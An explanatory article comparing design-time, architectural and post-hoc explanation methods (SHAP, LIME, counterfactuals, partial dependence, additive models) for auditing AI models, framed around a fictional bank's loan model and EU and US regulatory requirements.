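# Explaining AI models for audit: design-time, architectural and post-hoc methods compared

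## Explanations in an audit: timing, scope and the three approaches

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that studies how people can obtain reasons for what an AI model does. Much of the demand comes from regulated fields. Banks use predictive models to decide who gets a loan, and hospitals use them to flag scans for a second look. An organisation may have to justify such a model in an audit, in which someone who did not build the model (an internal reviewer, a bank examiner, a regulator's inspector) checks the organisation's account of it against evidence. The organisation can prepare that account in three ways: document why it designed the model as it did, build the model to produce reasons with each prediction, or apply a separate explanation method to the finished model.

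Take a fictional bank that trains a model on its past loans. The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay, from inputs such as income, existing debt, years in the current job and missed payments on earlier credit. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds 8%. A year after launch an auditor arrives, and may ask four things:

- Why did the bank refuse this person?
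- How does the model behave overall?
- Why did the bank choose this kind of model?
- Can the bank reproduce last year's explanation?

Explaining why one applicant was refused, with an estimate of 11%, means identifying what in her file pushed the estimate over the limit. Explaining the model's overall behaviour means describing patterns across thousands of applicants, most of whom never complained. The auditor also wants to know what the bank gained by choosing an ensemble of several hundred decision trees over a simple weighted sum of the inputs. Reproducing last year's explanation depends mostly on record-keeping. The bank retrained the model in spring, so an explanation from January describes a model no longer in use. To produce it again, the bank needs the old model, the applicant's data as they stood in January, and the settings of the procedure that generated the explanation, including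 the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

### Three approaches on one timeline

The bank first specifies the model, deciding what to predict, from which data and under what constraints. It then trains candidate models, compares them and selects one. After approval, the bank deploys the model to score real applicants, then monitors and retrains it for as long as it stays in use.

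A **design-time explanation** is evidence of why a model has the form it does, gathered while the model is being specified, trained and selected. For the loan model, this would be a file containing the bank's reasons for its definition of default, the inputs it considered and dropped, side-by-side test results for the weighted sum and the tree ensemble, and the name of whoever approved the choice. The bank can assemble all of this before the first applicant applies but very little of it afterwards, because a reason written down two years late is a reconstruction.

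An **architectural explanation** is one that the model's own structure produces as part of computing its prediction. The clearest example is a glass-box model, whose structure is simple enough that people can read its exact reasons from it. If the bank had used a scorecard, which adds or subtracts points for each input and compares the total with a limit, the points would both determine the decision and explain it. The bank would have to commit to this structure at specification, and the model would then produce an explanation with every decision after deployment.

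A **post-hoc explanation** comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. Many such procedures produce a feature attribution, which is a score for how much each input contributed to a prediction. The bank, or an outsider with access to the model, can run one at any time while the model still runs. The bank can use all three approaches on the same model.

Not everyone uses these names in the same way. Many authors recognise only two classes, "ante-hoc" (or "intrinsic") and "post-hoc". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review by Innani, You and colleagues (2026) of AI in the study of tissue slides, is typical. It defines an intrinsic explanation as part of the model's own computation and a post-hoc one as the product of a separate procedure, and it has no third class for the reasons behind the design. Records of those reasons fall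 instead under what it calls "transparency", meaning enough disclosure to scrutinise and reproduce a system, and "justifiability", meaning a defensible case for deploying it. Other authors use "design-time" for models with built-in explanations, since the designer decides on those early. An auditor who reads "explainable by design" in a vendor's brochure should therefore find out whether the vendor means a readable model or a record of the reasons behind the design.

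Whether a design file counts as an explanation depends on the definition used. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, adopt a definition from ordinary-language philosophy, on which explanations are answers to explicit or implicit questions that help someone understand something. They argue that this is closer to legal usage than rival definitions are. By that standard, a design file explains why the bank chose a tree ensemble, even if it contains nothing about what the trained model computes. It is still a limited explanation, because a bank can document its design choices perfectly and be unable to explain any individual refusal.

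### The properties to compare

*Timing* covers both when an explanation becomes available and how late the organisation can still choose it. The bank can leave a post-hoc analysis until the auditor asks, but it must make the comparison with the weighted sum before its choice if it wants to present that comparison as the reason.

*Scope* is what an explanation covers. A local explanation concerns one decision, for example that three missed payments raised an applicant's estimated risk from 6% to 11%. A global explanation concerns the whole model, for example that across all applicants, estimated risk rises with each missed payment up to the fourth and then levels off. An accurate explanation of one refusal doesn't show the auditor how the model treats self-employed people in general, and an average over all applicants can hide how it treated the one with a grievance. Design-time evidence is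 global, so it contains little about a refused applicant's own case.

An approach requires *model modification* if the organisation must redesign or retrain the model to use it. A post-hoc method leaves the bank's tree ensemble unchanged. If the bank switches to a scorecard, it must validate the new model, which will reject some people the old one accepted. Writing a design file doesn't change the model, but the comparisons in it may lead the bank to choose a different one.

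*Cost* includes staff time, computing time and any accuracy the bank gives up, and the three approaches incur it at different points. Careful documentation takes developers' time before launch. A built-in explanation adds to the development work and may constrain what the model can learn. A post-hoc method adds little cost until someone runs it, and that cost can then grow with every refusal that needs explaining.

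The remaining two properties concern faults that an auditor wants an explanation to reveal. *Capacity* is the range of functions a model can represent, and a model has a *capacity mismatch* when it has more or less capacity than its task and data support. If the bank has records of 4,000 loans and 200 defaults, a neural network with millions of adjustable parameters can memorise each defaulter, including details that have nothing to do with the default. A plain weighted sum has too little capacity if debt matters much more at low incomes than at high ones, because it gives debt the same weight for every applicant. Both models produce a probability for each applicant, and an auditor can't detect the mismatch by looking at the probabilities alone.

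A *domain prior* is an assumption about the subject matter that a model should follow, such as that more missed payments never lower credit risk. Past data can contradict it by accident. Suppose the bank used to lend to people with six or more missed payments only when a relative guaranteed the loan, and those loans mostly got repaid. If the model's data leaves out the guarantees, the model may treat the sixth missed payment as lowering risk. The assumption can also be wrong. The bank might have forced the model to treat more years in the same job as always safer, which could be wrong for people about to retire. So the auditor has to check both whether the model follows the bank's assumptions and whether the bank should have made them.

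An explanation that addresses the right question can still mislead. It may misdescribe what the model computes (a lack of *faithfulness*), or it may change when the input, random seed or settings change in ways that should not matter (a lack of *stability*). The bank's trouble with last January's explanation may come from instability as well as lost files. *Audit value* is how far an explanation helps an auditor answer a specific question with evidence that can be checked. It depends on the question, so the same attribution chart may establish why the bank refused one applicant but be useless for explaining why the bank preferred tree models.

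Some experts would ask for less explanation and more testing. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, classed ground truth, performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. On that view, if trials have shown that a tool works, nobody needs to explain how it reached each result. Innani and colleagues do not consider explainability strictly necessary everywhere, but think it contributes strongly to trust in high-stakes decisions and regulatory review. Lenders in the European Union have less choice, because the law gives some refused applicants a right to an explanation.

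### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places explanation duties on "high-risk" systems. These include credit scoring that can deny people a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The duties fall partly on the provider, who develops the system, and partly on the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both. Sovrano and colleagues distinguish three layers of duty: technical documentation, instructions for use, and explanations to affected people.

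Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its minimum contents. Much of the list is design-time explanation. The provider must describe the system's general logic, the key design choices and their rationale and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. Other items are relevant to reproducing an old explanation: the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, changes over its lifecycle, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. None of this requires the bank to keep the explanation it gave a particular applicant, so a bank could satisfy the annex and still fail the auditor's fourth question.

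According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use, which are written for the deployer, must state the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. That qualifier allows for a system with no explanation function of its own. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. At the bank, the overseer might be the loan officer who can overrule a refusal.

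These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended Act also exempts systems already in service on the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that launches its loan model in early 2027 may therefore not need an Annex IV file for years. If a redesign later brings the model under the Act, the bank can still run a post-hoc method on it, but it cannot recover design reasons that nobody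 recorded.

Article 86 gives rights to the applicant herself, who may obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The start date of this right is open to argument. Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave it as 2 August 2026. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, notes that the amendments do not change the dates of duties they do not address. On that reading the right already applies. A bank could reply that Article 86 covers only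 high-risk systems, and that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Section 1 of Chapter III apply.

The dispute matters less where another EU law already grants an explanation, since Article 86 only fills gaps left by other EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and it disclosed a score that showed very good credit standing, even though the assessment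 behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy. An expert for the Vienna court thought she should receive the data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert also thought she should receive a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

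The judges did not adopt that list. They held that the customer has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, but the company must still explain the calculation, however complex it is. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the loan model, the explanation might be that with one missed payment instead of three, the estimate would have been 7%, below the limit.

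The judgment prescribes no technique, and a bank could produce such a statement from a scorecard or with a post-hoc method. But the word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. A clear and plausible account of some other calculation fails the test, and the Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure behind the assessment that was actually used. The Court also held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests case by case. A bank may therefore have to give the regulator a formula and the applicant a few plain sentences.

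American guidance on bank models treats the matter as a risk of financial loss to the bank and gives applicants no rights. Its main text was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter of April 2011, until the three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticize banks for non-compliance, though they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor model risk management. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, so it applies to the loan model but not to a chatbot that drafts the refusal letters.

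Conceptual soundness, which bank validators know from SR 11-7, remains a component of validation, along with comparing predictions with real outcomes and monitoring the model in use. To evaluate it, reviewers assess and document how the model was designed, built and tested during development. Design includes the key modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments and selection of data. This assessment is close to a design-time explanation in both content and timing, since validation generally precedes first use. But the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies recognize that evaluating the theoretical construction of some models is less practical, and they name interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models as alternatives. A tree ensemble has little theory to examine, so the bank's validators would probably rely on those alternatives.

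They would have to rely even more on post-hoc methods if the bank had bought the model. Vendors often withhold code, data or methodology as proprietary. The agencies acknowledge this but still describe it as sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. If the vendor will not explain why it designed the model as it did, the bank has to learn what it can by running the finished model.

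## The case for explaining a finished model

Many organisations are in the same position as a bank that can only run its vendor's model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used because they relied on third-party models. A bank may be equally unable to retrain an in-house model, or rebuild it with explanations inside, because the developers have left or the bank has deleted the training data. In all these cases a post-hoc method still works, given some data to run the model on.

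*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language-processing models, gives reasons for explaining a finished model that apply equally to credit. When a model causes harm, a court may want an explanation long after deployment. Banks already check the quality of their models after building them, so a post-hoc method fits their procedures. It also cannot make the model's predictions worse. Madsen and colleagues add that companies rarely build explanations into their models, because that work is difficult and often has to start over for each task. If the refused applicant sues three years later, a bank that has kept the model and her data can even use a method invented after it trained the model.

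In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue more broadly for methods that treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. These model-agnostic methods work on any type of model, so the bank can choose its model for accuracy and separately choose an explanation that suits the reader. Readers differ widely in how much detail they can use. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. If the bank replaces its tree ensemble with a neural network, loan officers can keep the kind of chart they have learned to read, and validators can use it to compare the old and new models. But Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a black box may be unacceptable, or even illegal, where exact explanations are required.

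### An explainer that leaves accuracy unchanged

In *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*, Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026) call post-hoc explanation "the correct design". They work on software that monitors a changing network, such as payments between accounts, and flags suspicious links. StrGNN, a leading detector of this kind, scores each link but doesn't explain the score. They built an add-on that identifies, for every flagged link, which surrounding links drove the score and which moment in the recent past mattered most.

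The add-on attaches a multiplier between zero and one to each piece of evidence inside the detector. Lowering a multiplier shows how much the score depends on that piece. With every multiplier at one, the detector performs the same computation as before. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random anomalous link above a random normal one, was 0.8750 with and without the add-on. No individual score changed by more than about one ten-millionth.

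Nekka and colleagues give three reasons for the design. First, practitioners work with trained models that they cannot retrain, whereas self-explaining detectors require retraining and typically lose some accuracy. Second, training one model to both detect and explain mixes competing goals, so separating the tasks lets each improve on its own. Third, the same add-on could fit other detectors with a similar structure.

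The accuracy is unchanged because of how the add-on works, so it is not evidence that the explanations are right. The researchers did not test a self-explaining detector, so they did not measure the supposed loss of accuracy. They used one detector and one dataset of messages, with artificial anomalies. Their add-on also reads the detector's internal values, which a vendor might not share. Before measuring anything, they had to fix five defects in the detector's published code, including one that scrambled the order of the time steps, and a bank with a sealed model could not have made that repair.

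Four better-known methods can work from inputs and outputs alone, at least in some versions.

### Shapley values

According to the UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, SHAP is among the explanation methods that financial firms use most. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction.

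A simplified loan model has two inputs, income and missed payments, and predicts a default risk of 0.60 for one applicant. If the bank knew neither of her inputs, its best guess at the model's output would be the average over all applicants, 0.10. If it knew only her income, it would average the output over applicants with that income and get 0.20. If it knew only her missed payments, it would get 0.30. The task is to divide the rise of 0.50, from 0.10 to 0.60, between the two inputs.

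The difficulty is that each input's contribution depends on which one the bank learns first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

| Order | Income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Missed payments first | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average (the attribution) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The general formula does the same for any number of inputs:

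$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of input $i$, $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the bank knows only the inputs in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change in that average when the bank also learns input $i$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

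In the example, income alone adds 0.10 and missed payments alone add 0.20, but together they add 0.50. The extra 0.20 comes from their interaction. SHAP splits it equally between the two inputs, so income gets 0.20 and missed payments get 0.30. A model with no interaction, in which income always adds 0.20 and missed payments always add 0.30, would produce the same attributions for this applicant. An auditor who wants to know whether low income matters more for people with missed payments therefore needs the four averages or another method.

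Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness result. Among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one score per input, only Shapley values have all of three properties. The scores and the model's average prediction add up to the prediction being explained. An input that is absent gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall. So a bank that wants these properties has only one way to assign the scores.

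SHAP still needs a method for calculating the averages. Few applicants will match one person exactly on several inputs, so practical versions often assume that the inputs are independent and fill in the unknown ones with values from other applicants. This can create combinations that rarely occur in reality, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage, and the model's output for them then counts towards the explanation. The number of groups also doubles with each input, from 4 with two inputs to 16,384 with fourteen. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic version, avoids evaluating every group by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of them.

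For a plain weighted sum with independent inputs, each attribution is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The post-hoc explanation then agrees with what anyone could read from the model itself. Since post-hoc methods also work on readable models, Madsen and colleagues suggest using such agreement as a check.

SHAP is a local method because it divides one person's prediction among the inputs. Analysts often average the sizes of these attributions over many people to get a global ranking of inputs.

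### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the complex model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it on the reasoning that even a very complicated curve looks roughly straight close up. For one loan applicant, the procedure has four steps:

1. Create a few thousand altered copies of her file, with some inputs changed.
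2. Run the bank's model on every copy and record the predictions.
3. Give each copy a weight, which shrinks quickly the more the copy differs from her real file.
4. Fit a weighted sum with only a handful of inputs to the recorded predictions, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

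where $f$ is the bank's model, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, and $\pi_x$ is the closeness weighting around the applicant $x$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near her, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The user controls the trade-off between the two, for example by allowing five inputs in the explanation or ten.

Each explanation is designed to describe the model only near one case. For a wider view, Ribeiro and colleagues select a small, varied set of cases and show the explanation for each. They also warn that no weighted sum will fit well if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, though the user can measure and report the fit on the altered copies.

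In one of their examples, high accuracy hid a fault. They trained a classifier to tell messages in a discussion group about Christianity from messages in one about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. The LIME explanation for one message gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The explanation showed that the finished model had passed its test for a reason that would not hold elsewhere. But a person had to recognise that "Posting" was a bad reason. In a credit model, where a suspicious input may look sensible, a reviewer could easily miss such a fault.

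Applicants may find a list of coefficients as hard to understand as the model, so a bank might consider having a language model write the explanation. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) examines this idea for credit risk and concludes that language models are best suited to putting existing attribution rankings into words, and should not replace the methods that compute them.

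### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data that would have led to a different decision, whereas SHAP and LIME produce scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. They argue that people need explanations to understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time, and that they can do all this without knowing how the model works inside. A lender can therefore help applicants without disclosing its formula. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice accepted that this kind of explanation could be sufficient.

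Of all the changes that would flip the decision, the method looks for the smallest. Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues do the opposite. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the data:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's real file, $x'$ is the altered file and $y'$ is the prediction she needed. The first term penalises altered files that miss the target, and the search raises $\lambda$ until the result comes close enough. The second term, $d$, measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The suggested measure divides the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adds up the results. A change of 5,000 in debt then counts as small if debts differ widely. This measure also favours changing only a few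 inputs, which makes the result easy to put in a sentence.

Experiments by Wachter and colleagues show that the counterfactuals depend heavily on the distance measure. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from a student's earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned impossible students, including one with a grade average of −1.6. With the adjusted measure, and with race restricted to its two recorded values, the results were readable. For example, a student who had scored 39 in the exam would have received an average prediction with a score of 34. For Black students, the closest counterfactual included a change of race to white, which showed that the model used race. But they point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes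 only one of the things the decision depends on.

A counterfactual explains a single decision, and one decision usually has several. If a refused applicant learns that she would have got the loan with fewer missed payments, she can check whether the bank's records are correct, but she cannot undo a missed payment. If she would also have got the loan with less debt, it would be more useful to tell her that. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change.

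### Partial dependence

The partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is a global method. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes it as answering what the model would predict on average if one input had the same value for everyone. The bank sets every applicant's missed payments to zero, leaves all other inputs as they are, runs the model on everyone and averages the predictions. It repeats this with one missed payment, then two, and so on, and draws a line through the averages. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, write the calculation as

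$$\hat{f}_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{f}(x_S, x_{C,i})$$

where $x_S$ is the value chosen for the input of interest, $x_{C,i}$ stands for the other inputs of person $i$, and $N$ is the number of people.

A partial dependence line can hide opposite effects because it is an average. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which raising one input increased the outcome for about half of them and reduced it by the same amount for the rest. A model trained on these cases learned both patterns, yet its partial dependence line was almost flat. In the loan model, years in the current job could lower the estimated risk for younger applicants and raise it for people near retirement, and the plot might suggest that job tenure hardly matters. Goldstein and colleagues propose drawing a separate line for each person, called an individual conditional expectation curve. The partial dependence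 line is the average of these curves, and where they cross or fan out, the input interacts with other inputs. Neither plot establishes cause and effect. If the line rises with missed payments, the model's estimate rises with them, whether or not missed payments cause default.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes filing explanations according to their scope. Global explanations, such as averaged SHAP values, would go into the hazard log that England's National Health Service requires for health software. Counterfactual checks and explanations of single cases would support the record of how the developer tested the system. After release, the developer would track whether the explanations drift. The scheme is still a proposal, which Gigiu illustrates with a simulated sepsis warning system.

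### Whether an approximation is good enough

All of these methods compress the model, and critics object that an approximation of the model's reasoning cannot give real understanding. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, agree that the explanations are approximations but maintain that they can still give real understanding. They argue that human experts often give reasons that do not match the mental process behind their judgments, and that we rely on those experts anyway. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false.

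Hatherley and colleagues support this by citing experiments on users. In one, by Senoner and coauthors, radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of an AI. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the image regions behind its output, and they were better at overruling it when it was wrong. In another, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge opposite results, including a study in which people and AI together performed worse with explanations. They don't regard post-hoc methods as a complete solution, and would combine them with information about who designed the system, how and with what data.

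This defence is stronger in a clinic than in an audit. A doctor can benefit from a rough explanation if it leads to more correct diagnoses, and researchers can measure that benefit without knowing how closely the explanation matches the model. An auditor checking why the bank refused someone needs the explanation to match the model, and how closely it does so varies between methods and models.

### SHAP in a bank's capital model

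Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think global explanations matter mainly to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones mainly to customers. In *SHARC*, Vadrevu (2026) takes a different view of what supervisors need. The study concerns regulatory capital, the funds a bank must hold to absorb losses. It uses stressed value-at-risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time, calculated for severe market conditions.

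Traditional models calculate this figure with a fully specified formula. Vadrevu's model uses Gaussian process regression, which learns from data without a fixed formula and gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of spread). Vadrevu sees the difficulty of explaining such a model to supervisors as a primary barrier to its use, and proposes SHAP as the solution.

The model predicts a mean return and a standard deviation for each of seven stock indices, which gives the capital calculation 14 inputs. Vadrevu ran it through three fictional crises, each lasting 252 trading days: a war in West Asia, a climate shock, and the collapse of an AI bubble combined with new regulation. Kernel SHAP then divided the last day's capital figure among the 14 inputs. The baseline was the pre-crisis figure, so the attributions account for the change the crisis produced.

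The three crises produced similar losses of 2.22%, 2.10% and 2.16%, but the attributions differed. In the AI scenario, the S&P 500 fell by 45%, and its mean return contributed most to the loss. In the war scenario, the EURO STOXX 50, which fell by 40%, contributed most, while London's and Tokyo's indices, which fell by 30%, partly offset its contribution. In all three, mean returns mattered more than standard deviations. Vadrevu explains that volatility normally drives value-at-risk, but an index that must lose 40% in a year has a deeply negative average daily return, which outweighs any extra volatility. On this reading, a bank that wants to reduce its capital requirement should sell the positions concerned before it buys protection against volatility. Vadrevu suggests selling first when mean returns account for more than 80% of the loss.

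Vadrevu chose local explanations, arguing that auditors in the two capital reviews at issue, the bank's internal capital assessment (ICAAP) and the Federal Reserve's review of large banks (CCAR), have to check individual capital calculations, and that a summary of the model's average behaviour would not help them. Vadrevu leaves a global version for future research. Vadrevu also admits that producing and reading a separate chart for each of several hundred sub-portfolios would be a burden, and suggests reserving these charts for unusual results and regulatory submissions.

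The study offers less evidence than it appears to that its explanations are right. Vadrevu emphasises that the attributions account for the whole capital figure, but exact Shapley values do this for every model, good or bad. The main check was whether the indices that fell furthest received the largest attributions. Vadrevu counts it as passed in every scenario, but in the war scenario Hong Kong's Hang Seng fell by 45%, further than the EURO STOXX 50, and was not the largest contributor. The claim that the charts meet supervisors' requirements is also Vadrevu's own, and it relies partly on SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve had already replaced.

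More fundamentally, the 14 inputs are outputs of the Gaussian process models. SHAP divides the capital figure among the predicted returns and standard deviations, but it does not explain how the Gaussian processes, the part of the system that was hard to understand, produced those predictions. A supervisor who asks why the model predicted such a poor return for European shares would need another explanation.

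## The case for building the explanation into the model

Some researchers would spare the supervisor that second search by refusing to use a model that needs a separate explainer. The best-known argument for this position is a 2019 article by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, titled *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model in every case, because one that did would be a copy of the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the loan model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a refused applicant can't tell which group she is in.

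Rudin argued that, contrary to the usual objection, black boxes do not predict better than interpretable models on data such as loan files, in which each input already means something. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that use only age, sex and criminal history and predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant's lawyer can apply the rules by hand and object to them.

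Rudin expected to find such models in other fields too, because where many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is probably simple. She proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version of this rule would only require developers to report the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative. Our fictional bank could meet the weaker rule by testing a scorecard against its tree ensemble and showing the auditor the result.

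More recent work extends the argument to neural networks. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, review networks that produce an explanation with each prediction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace the trouble with post-hoc methods to ordinary training. It rewards only accurate predictions, so nothing pushes a network to develop internal parts that match human ideas, or to respond sensibly when an input is missing. Post-hoc methods assume such structure exists and try to recover it. Madsen and colleagues also draw a different lesson from the fact that many models can be equally good. A second training run could produce an equally accurate model that makes its predictions for different reasons, so even a faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model. They propose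 fixing the vocabulary of the explanation before training, so that every run has to use it.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

For the loan model, $E[y]$ is the estimated probability of default, $b$ is a baseline, and each $f_i$ is a curve, learned from the data, that depends on a single input. The function $g$ converts the probability to a scale on which the terms can be added, usually the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary logistic regression, but the curves can also level off or change direction. Explainable boosting machines build the curves from many small decision trees, and neural additive models use a small neural network for each input.

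Suppose the bank had used an additive model and it had produced the same 11% estimate for the refused applicant:

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.00 |
| Income | +0.15 |
| Existing debt | +0.30 |
| Years in current job | −0.04 |
| Three missed payments | +0.50 |
| Total | −2.09 (a probability of 11%) |

The bank's 8% limit corresponds to −2.44, so she is 0.35 over it. If the missed-payments curve is at 0.00 for one missed payment, her total with one instead of three would be −2.59, or 7%, and she would get the loan. If her debt contributed nothing instead of 0.30, her estimate would be 8.4%, still over the limit. The auditor can check all this with a calculator. The calculation uses no sampling or random seed, so it will give the same answer next year if the bank has kept the curves and her data.

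An auditor can check the whole model by reading its curves one at a time. The horizontal axis shows the input and the vertical axis shows what it adds to the log-odds. For example, the missed-payments curve might start at −0.16 for none, reach 0.50 at three and go flat after four. The rise of 0.66 between none and three multiplies the odds of default by about 1.9 for every applicant, whatever their income or debt. The change in percentage terms depends on the starting risk: 1% becomes 1.9%, and 30% becomes 45%. Opposite effects can cancel out in a partial dependence line, but not in this curve, because the model applies the same curve to everyone. A dip at the sixth missed payment would be visible. The auditor should also check how many applicants each part of a curve is based on, since the far end may be based on only a dozen.

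The drawback is that the model cannot represent interactions, such as debt mattering more at low incomes. Developers can add terms that depend on two inputs at once, which the auditor reads as heat maps, but fourteen inputs make 91 pairs, so developers have to choose a few. Correlated inputs can also make the curves misleading. If people with high incomes also tend to have large debts, training may attribute an effect to either input, and the curves will then describe the model exactly but give a poor picture of why people default.

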